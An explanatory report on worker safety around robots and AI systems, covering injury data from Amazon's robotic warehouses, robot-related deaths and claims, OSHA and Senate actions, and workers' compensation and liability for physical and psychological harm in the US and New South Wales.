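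Differences between people make it harder to set one limit on how many agents each person oversees. When Wu and colleagues analysed how much independence developers gave their agents, differences between developers accounted for about 28% of the variation, and differences between types of task for only 2%. These figures measure choices rather than capacity, but they suggest that two overseers doing the same job may want very different arrangements. An employer who sets one number of agents for a whole team should at least let a struggling overseer ask for fewer without losing pay.

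## Whether robots make warehouses and factories safer

Researchers have almost no health data on people like Ruth but a great deal on people like Omar, because American employers must log work injuries and many must send their records to OSHA. University researchers, unions and Amazon have compared Amazon's robotic warehouses with its traditional ones, and they disagree about which are safer.

### Fewer missed days, more strains

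The most careful comparison is *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (2025), by the business-school researchers Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran. They studied yearly injury records from 141 Amazon fulfilment centres between 2016 and 2020. Machines brought shelves to workers at the robotic centres, as they do for Omar, while workers at the traditional centres walked to the shelves. The researchers counted an injury as severe if the worker missed at least one day of work. The rate of severe injuries was 40% lower at the robotic centres than at the traditional ones, but the rate of non-severe injuries was 77% higher.

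George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) separates severe injuries, which include broken bones and bad falls, from non-severe ones, which include sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems. The researchers think that robots take over the long walks and heavy lifting but leave people with a narrower task that they have to do faster. Thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers gave some support for this. People who worked with robots called the job "not physically exhausting", but some had to pick items two to three times as fast as workers at traditional centres.

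If faster work causes the strains, they should increase most when a robotic warehouse is busiest. The researchers tested this by comparing how different kinds of injury changed at robotic and traditional centres around Black Friday and Prime Day. Suppose that in a busy month strains rise by 10 at a robotic centre and by 5 at a traditional one, while cuts and bruises rise by 3 at both. Subtracting the rise in cuts and bruises roughly allows for the extra staff and hours, and leaves 7 extra strains at the robotic centre and 2 at the traditional one. The difference of 5 might be due to the robots. The real data followed this pattern, which makes the researchers' explanation more convincing than it would be from the yearly figures alone.

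### What counts as a serious injury

Unions and journalists reached much worse conclusions about the same company. Anway's *Amazon's Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* reports that the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, found 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotic sites in 2019, over 54% more than at its other sites. Reveal, an investigative news outlet, found that the serious injury rate was 50% higher at robotic warehouses between 2016 and 2019, according to Engadget.

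Part of the disagreement comes from how the word "serious" is used. Omar's shoulder might keep him off picking for three weeks while he does lighter work, such as checking labels. The unions and Reveal would count that as a serious injury, but Burtch and his colleagues would not call it severe.

| What happens to the worker | Burtch and colleagues | Unions and Reveal | Amazon's lost-time rate |
|---|---|---|---|
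| Needs more than first aid, then returns to the same job | Non-severe | Not serious | Excludes it |
| Moves to light duty | Non-severe | Serious | Excludes it |
| Misses at least one day | Severe | Serious | Includes it |

Suppose a traditional warehouse has 100 serious injuries by the unions' definition, half with missed days and half with light duty. If light-duty cases rise as fast as other non-severe ones, then by the academic study's percentages, the same warehouse with robots would have 30 injuries with missed days and about 89 with light duty. The unions would report 19% more serious injuries, even though those with missed days, the most harmful kind, had fallen by 40%.

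The increase could reach 54% this way only if about 20 of the original 100 injuries involved missed days. The true share was probably larger, since such injuries were far more common at Amazon in 2019 than they are now. Definitions therefore explain how the two results can point in opposite directions, but they probably don't explain the whole gap.

They also reveal a weakness in the academic study, which measures severity by days missed. If an employer gives an injured picker desk work, an injury that would have counted as severe no longer does. The Nation (2024) reports that Amazon had 5.1 light-duty injuries per 100 employees, compared with 1.6 at other warehouses. If Amazon's robotic centres offered light duty more readily than its traditional ones did, some of the 40% fall would reflect injured workers being reassigned rather than work becoming safer. The test around Black Friday and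 Prime Day is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares types of injury.

### How a raw comparison can mislead

Amazon did not choose at random which warehouses would get robots. If it put them mainly in its busiest buildings, those buildings might have had more injuries even without robots. The invented figures below, in injuries per 100 workers, show how much this can distort a comparison between warehouses of equal size.

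| | With robots | Without robots |
|---|---|---|
| Injury rate at busy warehouses | 7 | 8 |
| Injury rate at quiet warehouses | 3 | 4 |
| Share of warehouses that are busy | 90% | 10% |
| Average injury rate | 6.6 | 4.4 |

Here robots make both busy and quiet warehouses safer, yet the average injury rate is 50% higher in warehouses with robots, the same gap that Reveal found. Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020) notes that Reveal's figures show only a correlation.

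Researchers try to solve this by comparing similar warehouses, but they can match them too closely. If robots lead managers to raise targets, and the faster pace injures people, a study that compares only warehouses with the same pace will leave those injuries out of its estimate of the robots' effect.

Following one warehouse over time avoids some of these problems. Anway recounts Reveal's finding that the serious injury rate at a warehouse in Tracy, California, nearly quadrupled in the four years after robots arrived. But Reveal also found that injury rates rose across Amazon's warehouses in each of four years, so robots may not account for the whole increase in Tracy.

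Amazon disputed Reveal's use of "serious" and said that the time it gives people to recover inflated the numbers. It later reported that in 2022 its robotic sites had a recordable injury rate 15% lower than its other sites, and a lost-time rate 18% lower, according to GeekWire's *New robots are making Amazon’s warehouses more efficient*. A recordable injury is one that an employer must enter in its injury log, usually because it needed more than first aid. Amazon did not say how many sites of each type it had compared. Its comparison is unadjusted, like the unions', and has the same weakness. Robotic sites may have improved between 2019 and 2022, or Amazon may have compared a different set of buildings.

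### Amazon's injury rates now

Amazon reports that its recordable injury rate in American warehousing fell by 16% in 2025 and has fallen by 39% over six years. Its lost-time injury rate has fallen by 79% over the same six years but did not improve in 2025. The lost-time rate may have fallen much more because the most serious injuries have become rarer, or because more injured workers are now given light duty instead of time off.

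The unions' measure, which includes injuries that lead to light duty, is less favourable. The Washington Post found 5.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's warehouses in 2020, and the Strategic Organizing Center's *In Denial* puts the rate at 6.6 in 2022. The center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025) found that Amazon's rate in 2024 was nearly twice that of other warehouses. Amazon had promised to halve its overall injury rate by 2025, but in 2024 the rate was still more than 80% above that goal.

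Warehousing is a fairly dangerous industry even without Amazon's figures. According to official 2024 statistics cited in Joye Law Firm's *The Hidden Safety Risks of Warehouse Automation*, warehousing had 4.8 recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers, compared with 2.3 across private industry, and 32 warehouse workers died.

Amazon compares its injury rates with official industry averages, but it is so large that its own injuries raise those averages. In 2024 it employed 39% of American warehouse workers and accounted for 56% of the industry's serious injuries, according to the Strategic Organizing Center's *Get back to work*. Those shares imply that its workers suffered serious injuries at about twice the rate of other warehouse workers, but at a rate only 44% above an average that includes Amazon.

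Workers' own accounts suggest more pain than the official rates do. *Half of Amazon's warehouse workers are injured after just 3 years* (Day, 2023) reports a University of Illinois Chicago survey of 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers, in which 41% said they had been hurt on the job there and 69% said they had taken unpaid time off in the previous month to recover from pain or exhaustion. The researchers recruited people through social media advertisements, and a pro-labour group paid for part of the work, so the sample may overrepresent workers who were injured or angry. Amazon dismissed the survey for these reasons. Still, injury logs may never record unpaid leave of this kind.

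Amazon presents robots as a remedy for strains and sprains, which make up more than half of its recordable injuries. Its newer machines include Robin and Cardinal, robot arms that sort and lift packages, and Proteus, which moves heavy carts. These could plausibly help, because they lift things themselves instead of bringing people more to lift. The 2016–2020 study provides little evidence about them, since Amazon introduced Cardinal and Proteus in 2022. The fall in injury rates doesn't show whether the robots helped either, because Amazon spent more than $2.5 billion on safety from 2019 onwards, on training and better equipment as well as robots.

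### Whether robots have to speed up the work

Workers in Amazon's early robotic warehouses had to handle as many as 400 items an hour, compared with about 100 in traditional warehouses, according to Carrier Management (2020). Candace Dixon had to put one item every 11 seconds on shelves that robots brought to her station. Anway recounts that after two months and nearly 100,000 items, Dixon had bulging discs and chronic back pain, which her doctor blamed entirely on the work.

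At another retailer, robots did not raise the pace of work. In *Unfulfilled*, Kowalski (2025) surveyed 1,506 hourly workers at 16 American warehouses owned by one company, which the study calls Sigma. Some warehouses used robots, some used conveyor belts, and some used carts that workers pulled by hand. All had the same goods, job roles and procedures, so the comparison is cleaner than most. Neither productivity targets nor actual productivity differed significantly between the three types of warehouse.

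Workers at the robotic sites still reported less say over their work, less variety, less support from supervisors and colleagues, and lower satisfaction than those who used carts. They also felt less secure in their jobs, although managers said they had not laid anyone off after bringing in robots. Physical demands were about the same. Workers at the conveyor sites gave similar answers to those at the robotic sites, so the cause may be machine-directed work in general.

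Some of Sigma's robots carried shelves to a fixed station, like Omar's, while others travelled around the warehouse with a worker. People who worked with the shelf-carrying kind reported higher physical demands, less support and a stronger wish to quit. Kowalski did not measure injuries and surveyed each site only once, so the results can't show that robots harmed anyone's health. The results do cover psychosocial hazards such as low control and poor support.

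Sigma's experience weakens the claim that robots inevitably speed up work, which supports making employers legally responsible for work pace. But the robot's design determines whether a worker stands at one station all day or walks beside the machine, so the manufacturer also affects working conditions.

### Robots and injuries in factories

The best evidence that robots prevent injuries comes from manufacturing. In *Industrial Robots, Workers’ Safety, and Health*, Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022) used OSHA's records of roughly 80,000 American workplaces a year from 2005 to 2011. Because they did not know which workplaces had robots, they estimated each area's exposure from the industries it had in 1990 and the number of robots those industries had nationwide. An area with many car plants in 1990, for example, would have a high estimated exposure.

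American firms might have bought robots for reasons that also affected injuries, such as a boom in orders. To reduce this problem, Gihleb and colleagues predicted American exposure to robots from their spread in nine European countries, which local American conditions would hardly affect. They also checked that injuries had not already been falling faster in the late 1990s in the areas that later gained more robots.

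An increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers reduced injuries by about 1.2 a year per 100 full-time workers, from an average of 7.1. In manufacturing, the reduction was 1.75. The study found no clear effect in transportation or in retail and wholesale trade, which had few industrial robots. Its definition of a robot excludes automated storage systems, so the results provide little evidence about Omar's workplace.

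The factory results are almost the reverse of Amazon's. Injuries that led to missed days, restricted duty or a job transfer fell by 0.84 per 100 workers, but injuries that led to missed days, counted separately, did not fall. Factory robots therefore seem to have prevented mainly the milder injuries, the kind that increased in Amazon's robotic warehouses. A likely reason is that a welding or painting robot takes over the repetitive task, while a robot that carries shelves takes over the walking and leaves the repetitive task to a person. The part of a job that a robot replaces is a better predictor of injuries than whether the workplace has robots.

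The same study found that the same increase in an area's exposure to robots raised deaths from drug or alcohol abuse by 10.5% and the number of days of poor mental health that people reported by 14.9%. It had no clear effect on suicides. These figures cover everyone in an area, including people who never work near a robot. Gihleb and colleagues attribute the increases to pressure on jobs and fear of losing them.

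Their results from Germany, where robots did not cause widespread job losses, support that explanation. They followed individual workers there and found less disability and no clear effect on mental health. Much of the American harm may therefore come from unemployment, or the fear of it, which safety law can do little about.

### Injuries from the robots themselves

Deaths caused directly by robots are rare in the United States. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023), a NIOSH study, found 41 in 26 years by searching official descriptions of fatal accidents for words such as "robot" and "driverless". Thirty-two of the deaths were in manufacturing. Thirty-four involved stationary robots and seven involved mobile ones. In 32 of the 41 deaths, the robot hit or crushed the person while moving under its own power.

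Most of the victims were doing something other than routine production work, and at least 24 died during maintenance. Where the records described the maintenance task, it was usually clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. In one case that NIOSH investigated, a driverless forklift restarted and crushed a worker who was removing debris from it. The share of death records that mentioned maintenance rose from 42% in the first half of the period to 73% in the second, but this may partly reflect longer descriptions in the later records.

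For Omar, clearing fallen goods from the robots' floor may therefore be the most dangerous part of the shift, although he spends far more of it picking. Layne recommends fully shutting off and locking out the power during non-routine work on traditional robots. That is harder in a warehouse where dozens of robots share a floor, because stopping them all to pick up one carton delays every order.

Injury claims show a similar concentration in factories. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,076 claims identified by NIOSH and Ohio's state insurer. About 85% involved only medical treatment or at most seven days off work. Yearly claims fell by 51% over the period, even as robots became more common. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards and technology may have helped, but they had no comparison group and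 did not know how many robots Ohio's employers were using.

Only four of the Ohio claims came from transport, warehousing and utilities combined. The researchers could find a claim only if its short description pointed to a robot, so the low count doesn't show that warehouse robots are safe.

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022. Mobile robots caused 23 of them, mostly breaking people's legs and feet, while stationary robots mainly amputated fingers and broke bones in the head and torso. American warehouses recorded 77,000 injuries and illnesses of all kinds in 2024. The two figures cover different levels of severity, but they suggest that collisions with robots are a small part of the danger in warehouses. Better sensors and brakes might protect Omar's foot without preventing many of the more common injuries.

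Hardly any of this evidence concerns robots that run on modern AI. Most of the deaths in Layne's study appeared to involve traditional industrial robots, and the Ohio claims end in 2020. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* describes Washington State's investigations of one death and two severe injuries involving newer types of robot.

In November 2023, a robot arm at a produce-sorting centre in South Korea crushed a technician who was checking its sensor. Police thought it had misidentified him as a box of vegetables. Maintenance on live machines has long been dangerous, and machines that can misidentify what is in front of them add a newer risk.

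There are no useful injury statistics for humanoid robots. So few work among ordinary employees that a low injury count would be weak evidence of safety. In November 2025, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, a humanoid maker, sued the company, alleging that it fired him after he warned that its robots could fracture a human skull. Figure denied this and said it dismissed him for poor performance.

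### What regulators and the Senate did about Amazon

OSHA warned about strain in Amazon's robotic warehouses long before most of the research on it. According to Carrier Management, the agency sent a hazard alert letter in 2015 about ergonomic risks at one of them, in New Jersey. Such letters carry no penalty. In 2023, after inspections at several warehouses, OSHA cited Amazon for exposing workers to ergonomic hazards. Amazon contested the citations.

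Washington State, which enforces its own safety law, went further and challenged the pace of work itself. Its inspectors alleged that Amazon's monitoring and discipline of workers were directly connected to their muscle and joint injuries, according to Day. After weeks of hearings in 2023, an appeals judge and then the state's Board of Industrial Insurance Appeals vacated the citations for a hazardous pace. California's quota fines were for failing to give workers written notice, so Washington's case was a much more direct test of whether a regulator could prove that warehouse work was too fast.

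Bernie Sanders, then chair of the US Senate committee responsible for labour, opened an inquiry into Amazon in June 2023. Its interim report in July 2024 called sales peaks such as Prime Day a "major cause" of injuries, according to Automated Warehouse's *Warehouse safety can improve with automation, says Locus Robotics*. This agrees with the academic finding about strains in busy periods. The final report in December accused Amazon of manipulating its injury data, according to Axios' *Amazon manipulates worker injury data, Senate panel's probe alleges* (2024).

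The Senate report relied heavily on Amazon's internal research. One study, Project Soteria, looked for a link between injuries and the way Amazon pushed workers to meet performance targets. Another estimated how many items a picker at a robotic warehouse could handle in a shift before back injuries became more likely. The committee said Amazon had not made the changes its own staff recommended. 3E, a safety-information company, reports that Amazon called the Soteria document outdated and said others had debunked it. Amazon also pointed out that its American recordable rate fell 28% between 2019 and 2023.

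Even if the internal estimate was wrong, it shows that a company that records every pick and injury can estimate a workload limit for its own warehouses. Under laws like the New South Wales Act, which leaves "excessive" workloads undefined, such a company would find it hard to argue that nobody could have known what was excessive.

Later in December 2024, OSHA and Amazon settled the federal ergonomics cases, which covered 10 sites. Amazon paid $145,000 and agreed to ergonomic measures across its American warehouses under federal OSHA's authority, and OSHA withdrew nine of the 10 citations. The fine was tiny for a company of Amazon's size, but the agreement covered many more workers than winning the cases at 10 sites could have. Because the cases settled, no court decided whether the pace of robotic picking is a recognised hazard under the general duty clause, and an inspector who wanted to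 cite Omar's employer for it would have to prove that from the beginning.

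## Who pays when a worker is harmed

OSHA penalties go to the US Treasury, so none of the $145,000 that Amazon paid to settle the agency's ergonomics cases went to injured workers. Injured workers get money mainly from workers' compensation, which covers a crushed foot much more reliably than exhaustion.

### The bargain behind workers' compensation

Until the early twentieth century, an injured American worker usually had to sue the employer and prove negligence. The employer could often win by showing that the worker had been careless or had accepted the risk, or that a coworker had caused the injury. Most workers got little, although a few won large sums. The states replaced this system with one in which an insurer pays for injuries at work without proof of fault, and in exchange the worker generally cannot sue the employer. Lawyers call this limit on lawsuits the exclusive remedy.

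One advantage of the workers' compensation bargain in accidents with AI is that the injured worker doesn't have to explain why the system failed. If a robot crushes Omar's foot because its software didn't recognise him, he has to show only that the injury arose from his work. He doesn't need the experts and system logs that a negligence case would need.

In return, he gives up a good deal of money. Suppose he earns $900 a week, misses 12 weeks of work and needs treatment costing $45,000. Many states pay about two-thirds of lost wages up to a maximum, so he would get $600 a week, or $7,200, and lose the other $3,600. The insurer would pay for the treatment and perhaps add a sum for permanent damage to the foot, but it would pay nothing for pain.

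His shoulder is a harder case. Most states cover injuries that develop gradually, but the insurer may blame age or an old sports injury, and Omar would need a doctor to connect the damage to his work. He still could not sue the retailer for setting the pace too high.

The main exception to the exclusive remedy is for employers who deliberately harm workers, but states define "deliberately" differently. Michigan requires proof that the employer specifically intended an injury, or knew that one was certain and wilfully disregarded it. New Jersey's test is easier for workers to meet. In 2002 its Supreme Court let a factory worker sue an employer that had kept a machine's safety guard tied up for years, releasing it only when OSHA inspectors came. A manager who switched off a robot's person-detector to save time would be at greater legal risk in New Jersey than in Michigan. Forty logged emergency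 stops at one corner probably wouldn't satisfy Michigan's test, because they show only that an injury was likely.

Workers can also usually sue an employer that failed to buy required insurance. Texas lets private employers opt out of the system, but those that do lose the protection of the exclusive remedy.

Outside these exceptions, the bar on lawsuits is broad. In 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed a man's suit against the company that administered his former employer's workers' compensation claims. The judge called his claims serious but held that he had to take them back to the state's compensation board.

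### Suing the company that made or installed the robot

The exclusive remedy rule protects the employer, and usually fellow employees, from lawsuits, but not the companies that made or installed the robot. Omar could claim compensation and also sue those companies. He would have to prove that the robot was defective or that someone was negligent, but he could recover all his lost wages, plus damages for pain.

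Suppose a jury valued his losses at $400,000 and found him 20% at fault for crossing a marked line. In most states he would get $320,000. His compensation insurer could normally reclaim what it had paid, $52,200 in this example, and his lawyer would take a share of the rest. A worker with a minor injury will seldom find a lawsuit worthwhile, because hiring experts may cost more than the claim is worth.

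One such case arose from the death of Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician at a car-parts plant in Michigan. In *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan describes an assembly line divided into zones by walls that could rise and fall. On July 7, 2015, a robot had stopped while reaching over a lowered wall, apparently because it could not pick up a misaligned trailer hitch. Holbrook climbed over the wall to deal with it. She should have gone to the next zone's door and pressed a button that shut the zone down.

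The next zone was therefore still live. Its sensors could register a full fixture as empty if a part moved by just four millimetres. This probably happened, and another robot came in with a new part and crushed her head. Within hours, someone reprogrammed the line so that opening any door stopped all of it.

Holbrook's husband sued several companies, including Prodomax, the integrator that had built the line. He argued that its control program should always have stopped the whole line. He also argued that the program was not a product, because Michigan caps some damages in product cases and he hoped to avoid the cap by suing for ordinary negligence. The companies replied that software was a product, and the court agreed. The cap would still not apply if a jury found gross negligence.

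The court also refused to let Holbrook's breach of the safety rules excuse Prodomax. Under Michigan law, a manufacturer is not liable for misuse it could not reasonably foresee. Prodomax had foreseen this misuse, since the lowered wall was there partly to stop people climbing across. The wall stood only 37 inches above a platform beside it. The product claims against Prodomax could therefore go ahead. The ruling matters for warehouses, where people under time pressure take predictable shortcuts.

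*Holbrook* is one federal court's prediction of what Michigan's own courts would decide. In *Software Liability* (2022), the law firm Faegre Drinker notes that American courts have largely held that software is not a product, and suggests that *Holbrook* may be an outlier. The case was also slow. Law360 reports that a judge did not release one robot maker until 2019, on the ground that none of its machines were involved. The ruling on software came in 2021, six years after Holbrook died.

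Part of the delay came from a dispute over who counted as Holbrook's employer. She worked for Ventra Ionia, but its affiliate Flex-N-Gate had ordered the assembly line and also claimed the protection of Michigan's compensation law. The court refused to dismiss the case on that ground, though it later released Flex-N-Gate for other reasons.

A more recent suit tests the exclusive remedy. Manufacturing Dive reports that Peter Hinterdobler, a former robotics technician at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, is seeking $51 million from Tesla and the robot maker Fanuc. He was helping an engineer take a robot apart in July 2023 when, he says, its arm swung free, threw him to the floor and knocked him unconscious. He puts his medical costs at about $1 million so far. Tesla has asked the court to dismiss the claims against it because workers' compensation is his only remedy. If the court agrees,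 he can still pursue Fanuc, which may blame the way Tesla moved and dismantled the robot. Injured workers can depend heavily on evidence held by their employer, and Hinterdobler says Tesla has refused to give him video of the accident.

In Arizona, a person who monitors a robot may be sued along with its maker when it injures someone. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026), Trudy Perez, then a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University, was at work in September 2023 when a delivery robot allegedly reversed into her and knocked her down. Arizona requires someone to monitor such robots and be able to take control. Perez is suing the maker, Starship Technologies, and an unnamed remote operator, who she says either failed to step in or steered the robot into her. Starship denies fault and blames Perez's negligence, earlier injuries and a third party.

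An employer usually has to pay for an employee's negligence on the job, so the operator may never pay anything personally. But being named in a lawsuit is still stressful, and Omar's colleagues do not share that risk. If an overseer at his own company let a robot hit him, the exclusive remedy rule would normally protect that overseer too.

### Ruth's illness in an American compensation claim

Suppose that after a year of working with six AI agents, Ruth develops depression and her doctor tells her to stop work. This kind of claim is the hardest for compensation schemes because no physical injury came first. If a robot had broken her leg and she had become depressed during her recovery, most states would treat the depression as a consequence of the broken leg.

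The worker would first need a recognised diagnosis. The World Health Organization classifies burnout as an occupational phenomenon rather than a medical condition, so a claim for burnout alone would probably fail. With a recognised diagnosis, the outcome would depend on where she lived.

Ohio generally does not compensate a worker for a mental condition unless it was caused by a physical injury. Florida has a similar rule, with exceptions for emergency workers. Arizona allows a claim only if "unexpected, unusual or extraordinary stress" at work, or a physical injury, was a substantial contributing cause of the condition.

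The result of a test for unusual stress depends on which workers Ruth is compared with. Four refund requests in a minute would be unusual for an ordinary customer-service worker, but perhaps not for an overseer of AI agents. If every retailer gives its overseers six agents, an insurer can argue that Ruth's stress is normal for her job. The test works least well when a harmful practice is standard across an industry, and a new occupation has no earlier, healthier standard for comparison.

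California's test depends instead on the cause of the illness. Events at work must be the predominant cause, meaning more than half of all causes combined, and the employee must normally have worked for the employer for at least six months. This test seems to suit Ruth better, because ordinary stress can count if it contributed enough to the illness. But a psychiatrist has to estimate what percentage of the illness work caused, and much of the evidence about overseers comes from surveys that cannot separate work from other causes even for a large group.

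California also excludes an illness if a lawful personnel action, taken in good faith, was a substantial cause, meaning it accounts for at least 35 to 40% of the illness. Suppose a psychiatrist attributes 60% of Ruth's depression to her job and 40% to a divorce. She passes the first test, but if 40 of those 60 percentage points come from a written warning about a fraudulent refund she approved, the insurer can defeat the whole claim by showing that the warning was lawful and given in good faith.

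Many states have some version of this exclusion. Without it, an employer might have to pay compensation whenever a fair appraisal upset someone. But the exclusion works poorly for workers who oversee AI, because employers often blame them for a machine's error through a warning or a poor appraisal. Ruth could argue that the warning was in bad faith if her manager knew she had no time to read the request, and the software's logs might help her prove it.

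Whether a worker who is denied compensation can sue instead depends on the state. In a case brought by a shop worker after a robbery, Ohio's Supreme Court decided in 1998 that the exclusive remedy rule does not protect an employer from a negligence suit over a purely psychological injury that compensation excludes. An Ohio worker who oversees an AI system can therefore sue over such an injury, but has to prove the employer was at fault. California's courts have applied the rule more broadly to distress caused by ordinary workplace decisions, so a worker there may be unable either to get compensation or to sue.

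### How New South Wales narrowed its scheme

The clearest recent change is in New South Wales, where safety law covers psychological harm and a new statute will regulate work that software allocates. On July 1, 2026, the state made it harder to claim compensation for psychological injuries, the same day its stricter rule on codes of practice took effect.

A worker now has to show that a "relevant event" caused the injury, that the event had a real and direct connection with the job, and that employment was the main contributing factor. The Personal Injury Commission's *Workers compensation changes to commence 1 July 2026* (2026) lists the events, which include violence, bullying, harassment, vicarious trauma and excessive work demands. The older rules still apply to police officers, paramedics, firefighters, coal miners and volunteers.

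Ruth would have to base her claim on excessive work demands. Under New South Wales' *Workers Compensation Legislation Amendment Act 2025*, these must be repeated or persistent, unreasonable in all the circumstances, and "beyond the requirements expected of the worker's role". Her claim could fail on the last condition. If the retailer hired her to watch six agents, that is what it expects of her role, however exhausting the work is. An overseer who started with three agents and got three more after a software update would have a better claim.

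Other parts of the definition help her. The tribunal must consider staffing levels, the level of control over her tasks, any unreasonable surveillance, and repeated and serious breaches of safety law by the employer. A record of warnings from SafeWork NSW could therefore support a compensation claim. But the tribunal must also consider the usual patterns of work in the industry, which raises the same difficulty as Arizona's test. Monotony is not on the list of events, so reading thirty faultless transcripts in a row would not by itself support a claim.

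Vicarious trauma would suit people who review disturbing material, but its definition may not cover everything they see. It requires repeated exposure to "the traumatic experiences of others that result from traumatic incidents". A moderator who watches footage of a real killing qualifies fairly easily. If an AI system invented the killing, no one had the experience, and an insurer could argue that the definition excludes it. The legislators probably had social workers and lawyers in mind. The regulations can add other events, which would be a simple way to close this gap.

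The procedure has also become more demanding. Cueto reports that workers must describe specific incidents, with dates and the people involved, rather than simply allege stress. Ruth may find it hard to name a person because software sent her the requests, but the same software recorded the time of each one. If the employer disputes that the demands were excessive, she must first ask the state's Industrial Relations Commission to decide. HSF Kramer says insurers have 42 days to decide these claims. While they investigate, they must start interim weekly payments within seven days and cover up to $7,500 of treatment.

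The claim can still fail if reasonable management action caused the injury. The 2025 Act originally excluded injuries "predominantly caused" by such action, but the Personal Injury Commission now describes the test as whether the action was the "significant cause". The Act's list of management actions includes discipline, appraisal, training and transfer, but not setting workloads. Ruth may therefore be able to argue that her employer's choice of six agents falls outside the exclusion.

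If she succeeds, weekly payments for a psychological injury stop after 130 weeks (two and a half years) unless a doctor assesses her as severely and permanently impaired. Assessors express the degree of impairment as a percentage of "whole person impairment", and the threshold for continued payments will rise in stages.

| Psychological injury notified or claimed from | Impairment needed for full access beyond 130 weeks |
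|---|---|
| July 1, 2026 | At least 25% |
| July 1, 2027 | More than 26% |
| July 1, 2029 | At least 28% |

Workers with at least 21% impairment may get another 52 weeks of payments at a reduced rate. Treatment normally ends a year after the weekly payments do. The threshold for a lump sum stays at 15%.

The figures in the table also determine who can sue the employer for damages. Not all Australian schemes bar negligence suits as completely as American ones do, but in New South Wales few people with a psychological injury will now qualify to bring one. Healthed's *NSW psychological injury reforms* reports that 1,514 workers from the 2024–25 accident year had a psychological injury assessed at 15% or more. Only 88 of them, fewer than 6%, reached 25%.

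### The cost argument and the unions' reply

The government's case for the changes is financial. Cueto reports that the average cost of a psychological injury claim rose from A$146,000 in 2019–20 to A$288,542 in 2024–25. The state expected that, without changes, premiums would rise by 36% over the three years to 2028, costing employers an extra A$1 billion a year. It has frozen the rates at which it collects premiums until the end of the 2027–28 premium year, and most employers will now pay the first two weeks of weekly benefits themselves.

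Claims that nearly double in cost within five years are a real problem, because a compensation scheme that runs out of money can't help anyone. The average cost doesn't show why claims became more expensive. Workers may have been sicker, treatment may have been slow, or disputes may have kept people off work for longer. A higher impairment threshold reduces the scheme's costs in all three cases without addressing the cause.

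Unions object that the threshold cuts off people who cannot work. In Green Left's *Unions NSW, Greens criticise Labor’s workers compensation changes*, Unions NSW cites "repeated evidence" that a worker with more than 21% impairment has no capacity to work. If that is right, a worker assessed at 24% will lose weekly payments after at most three and a half years and be unable to earn a wage. The cost will fall on the worker's family and on public benefits.

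The government can answer that prevention is better than compensation, since inspectors can act on a hazard before anyone becomes ill. It has put $127.7 million into enforcement. Two prosecutions outside the state's own system show the penalties courts may impose. A Commonwealth agency was fined $188,000 in late 2025 over the psychosocial risks of a performance-management process, and a Victorian public body had to pay almost $380,000 in 2023 over a toxic workplace culture.

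Those fines don't help the people already harmed, and an employer pays one only if an inspector finds the problem and a prosecution succeeds. Employers pay for compensation more regularly, through premiums. By narrowing compensation, the state has made its safety record depend more on a fairly small number of inspectors. That is a considerable risk for overseers, because their hazard is new and their workplaces look harmless.

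### What happened to content moderators

Cases brought by content moderators are the closest precedent for harm from reviewing digital material. Moderators decide whether violent or sexual posts should stay online, often under time pressure and through software that feeds them one item after another. Unlike Ruth, they risk trauma more than overload, so their cases apply better to people who check an AI system's most disturbing output than to people who check its refunds.

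The largest dispute is in Kenya. Sama, an outsourcing company, employed moderators in Nairobi to review posts for Meta, the owner of Facebook. ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* reports that some moderators told the Associated Press they were paid about $414 a month to watch horrific material for eight hours a day. They accused Sama of doing little to provide counselling. Both companies have defended their employment practices.

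Toussaint Nothias of New York University traces the litigation. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, irregular pay and inadequate mental health support. In January 2023 Meta decided to close the Nairobi operation, and 183 moderators sued that March over their dismissal. Meta argued that it had no presence in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. A judge nevertheless ruled that Meta was their "true employer", partly because they worked on Facebook's software.

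In June 2023 the court ordered interim psychiatric and psychological care for the moderators. Mediation failed later that year, and the court refused to hold Meta in contempt. Meta lost an appeal over jurisdiction in September 2024. That December the moderators' lawyers filed medical reports in which the head of mental health at Kenyatta National Hospital diagnosed more than 140 moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and other conditions, according to CNN's *Facebook inflicted ‘lifelong trauma’ on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (2024).

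These diagnoses come from people who were suing, so they can't show how common PTSD is among moderators generally. They are still stronger evidence of illness than the surveys and interviews about overseers of AI agents.

The case has moved slowly since then. Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the court ordered a Meta executive and several others to face questions about their written evidence. The 187 former moderators in the combined case dispute the executive's statements that Meta played no part in hiring or dismissing them and that its moderation system had no surveillance features. The court did not decide on damages in that ruling. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* reports another suit, in which 30 former moderators are seeking 3.6 billion shillings, or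 120 million each. Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a Kenyan campaign group, The Oversight Lab, was still calling for compensation.

American moderators, who also worked for outside firms, did get money from Facebook. In 2021 a California judge approved a settlement with more than 10,000 moderators who said the company had failed to protect them from psychological injury, Bizcommunity reports. A settlement leaves the legal questions open, so another company could still deny that it owes such workers anything.

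### Contractors and outsourced overseers

Ruth's employment status could matter as much as her diagnosis. Workers' compensation generally covers employees, and many people who check AI output are freelancers working through online platforms. If Ruth were genuinely an independent contractor, she would have no claim on an employer's policy for either a broken wrist or depression. She could sue the company, since the exclusive remedy rule would not apply, but she would have to prove that it owed her a duty and breached it.

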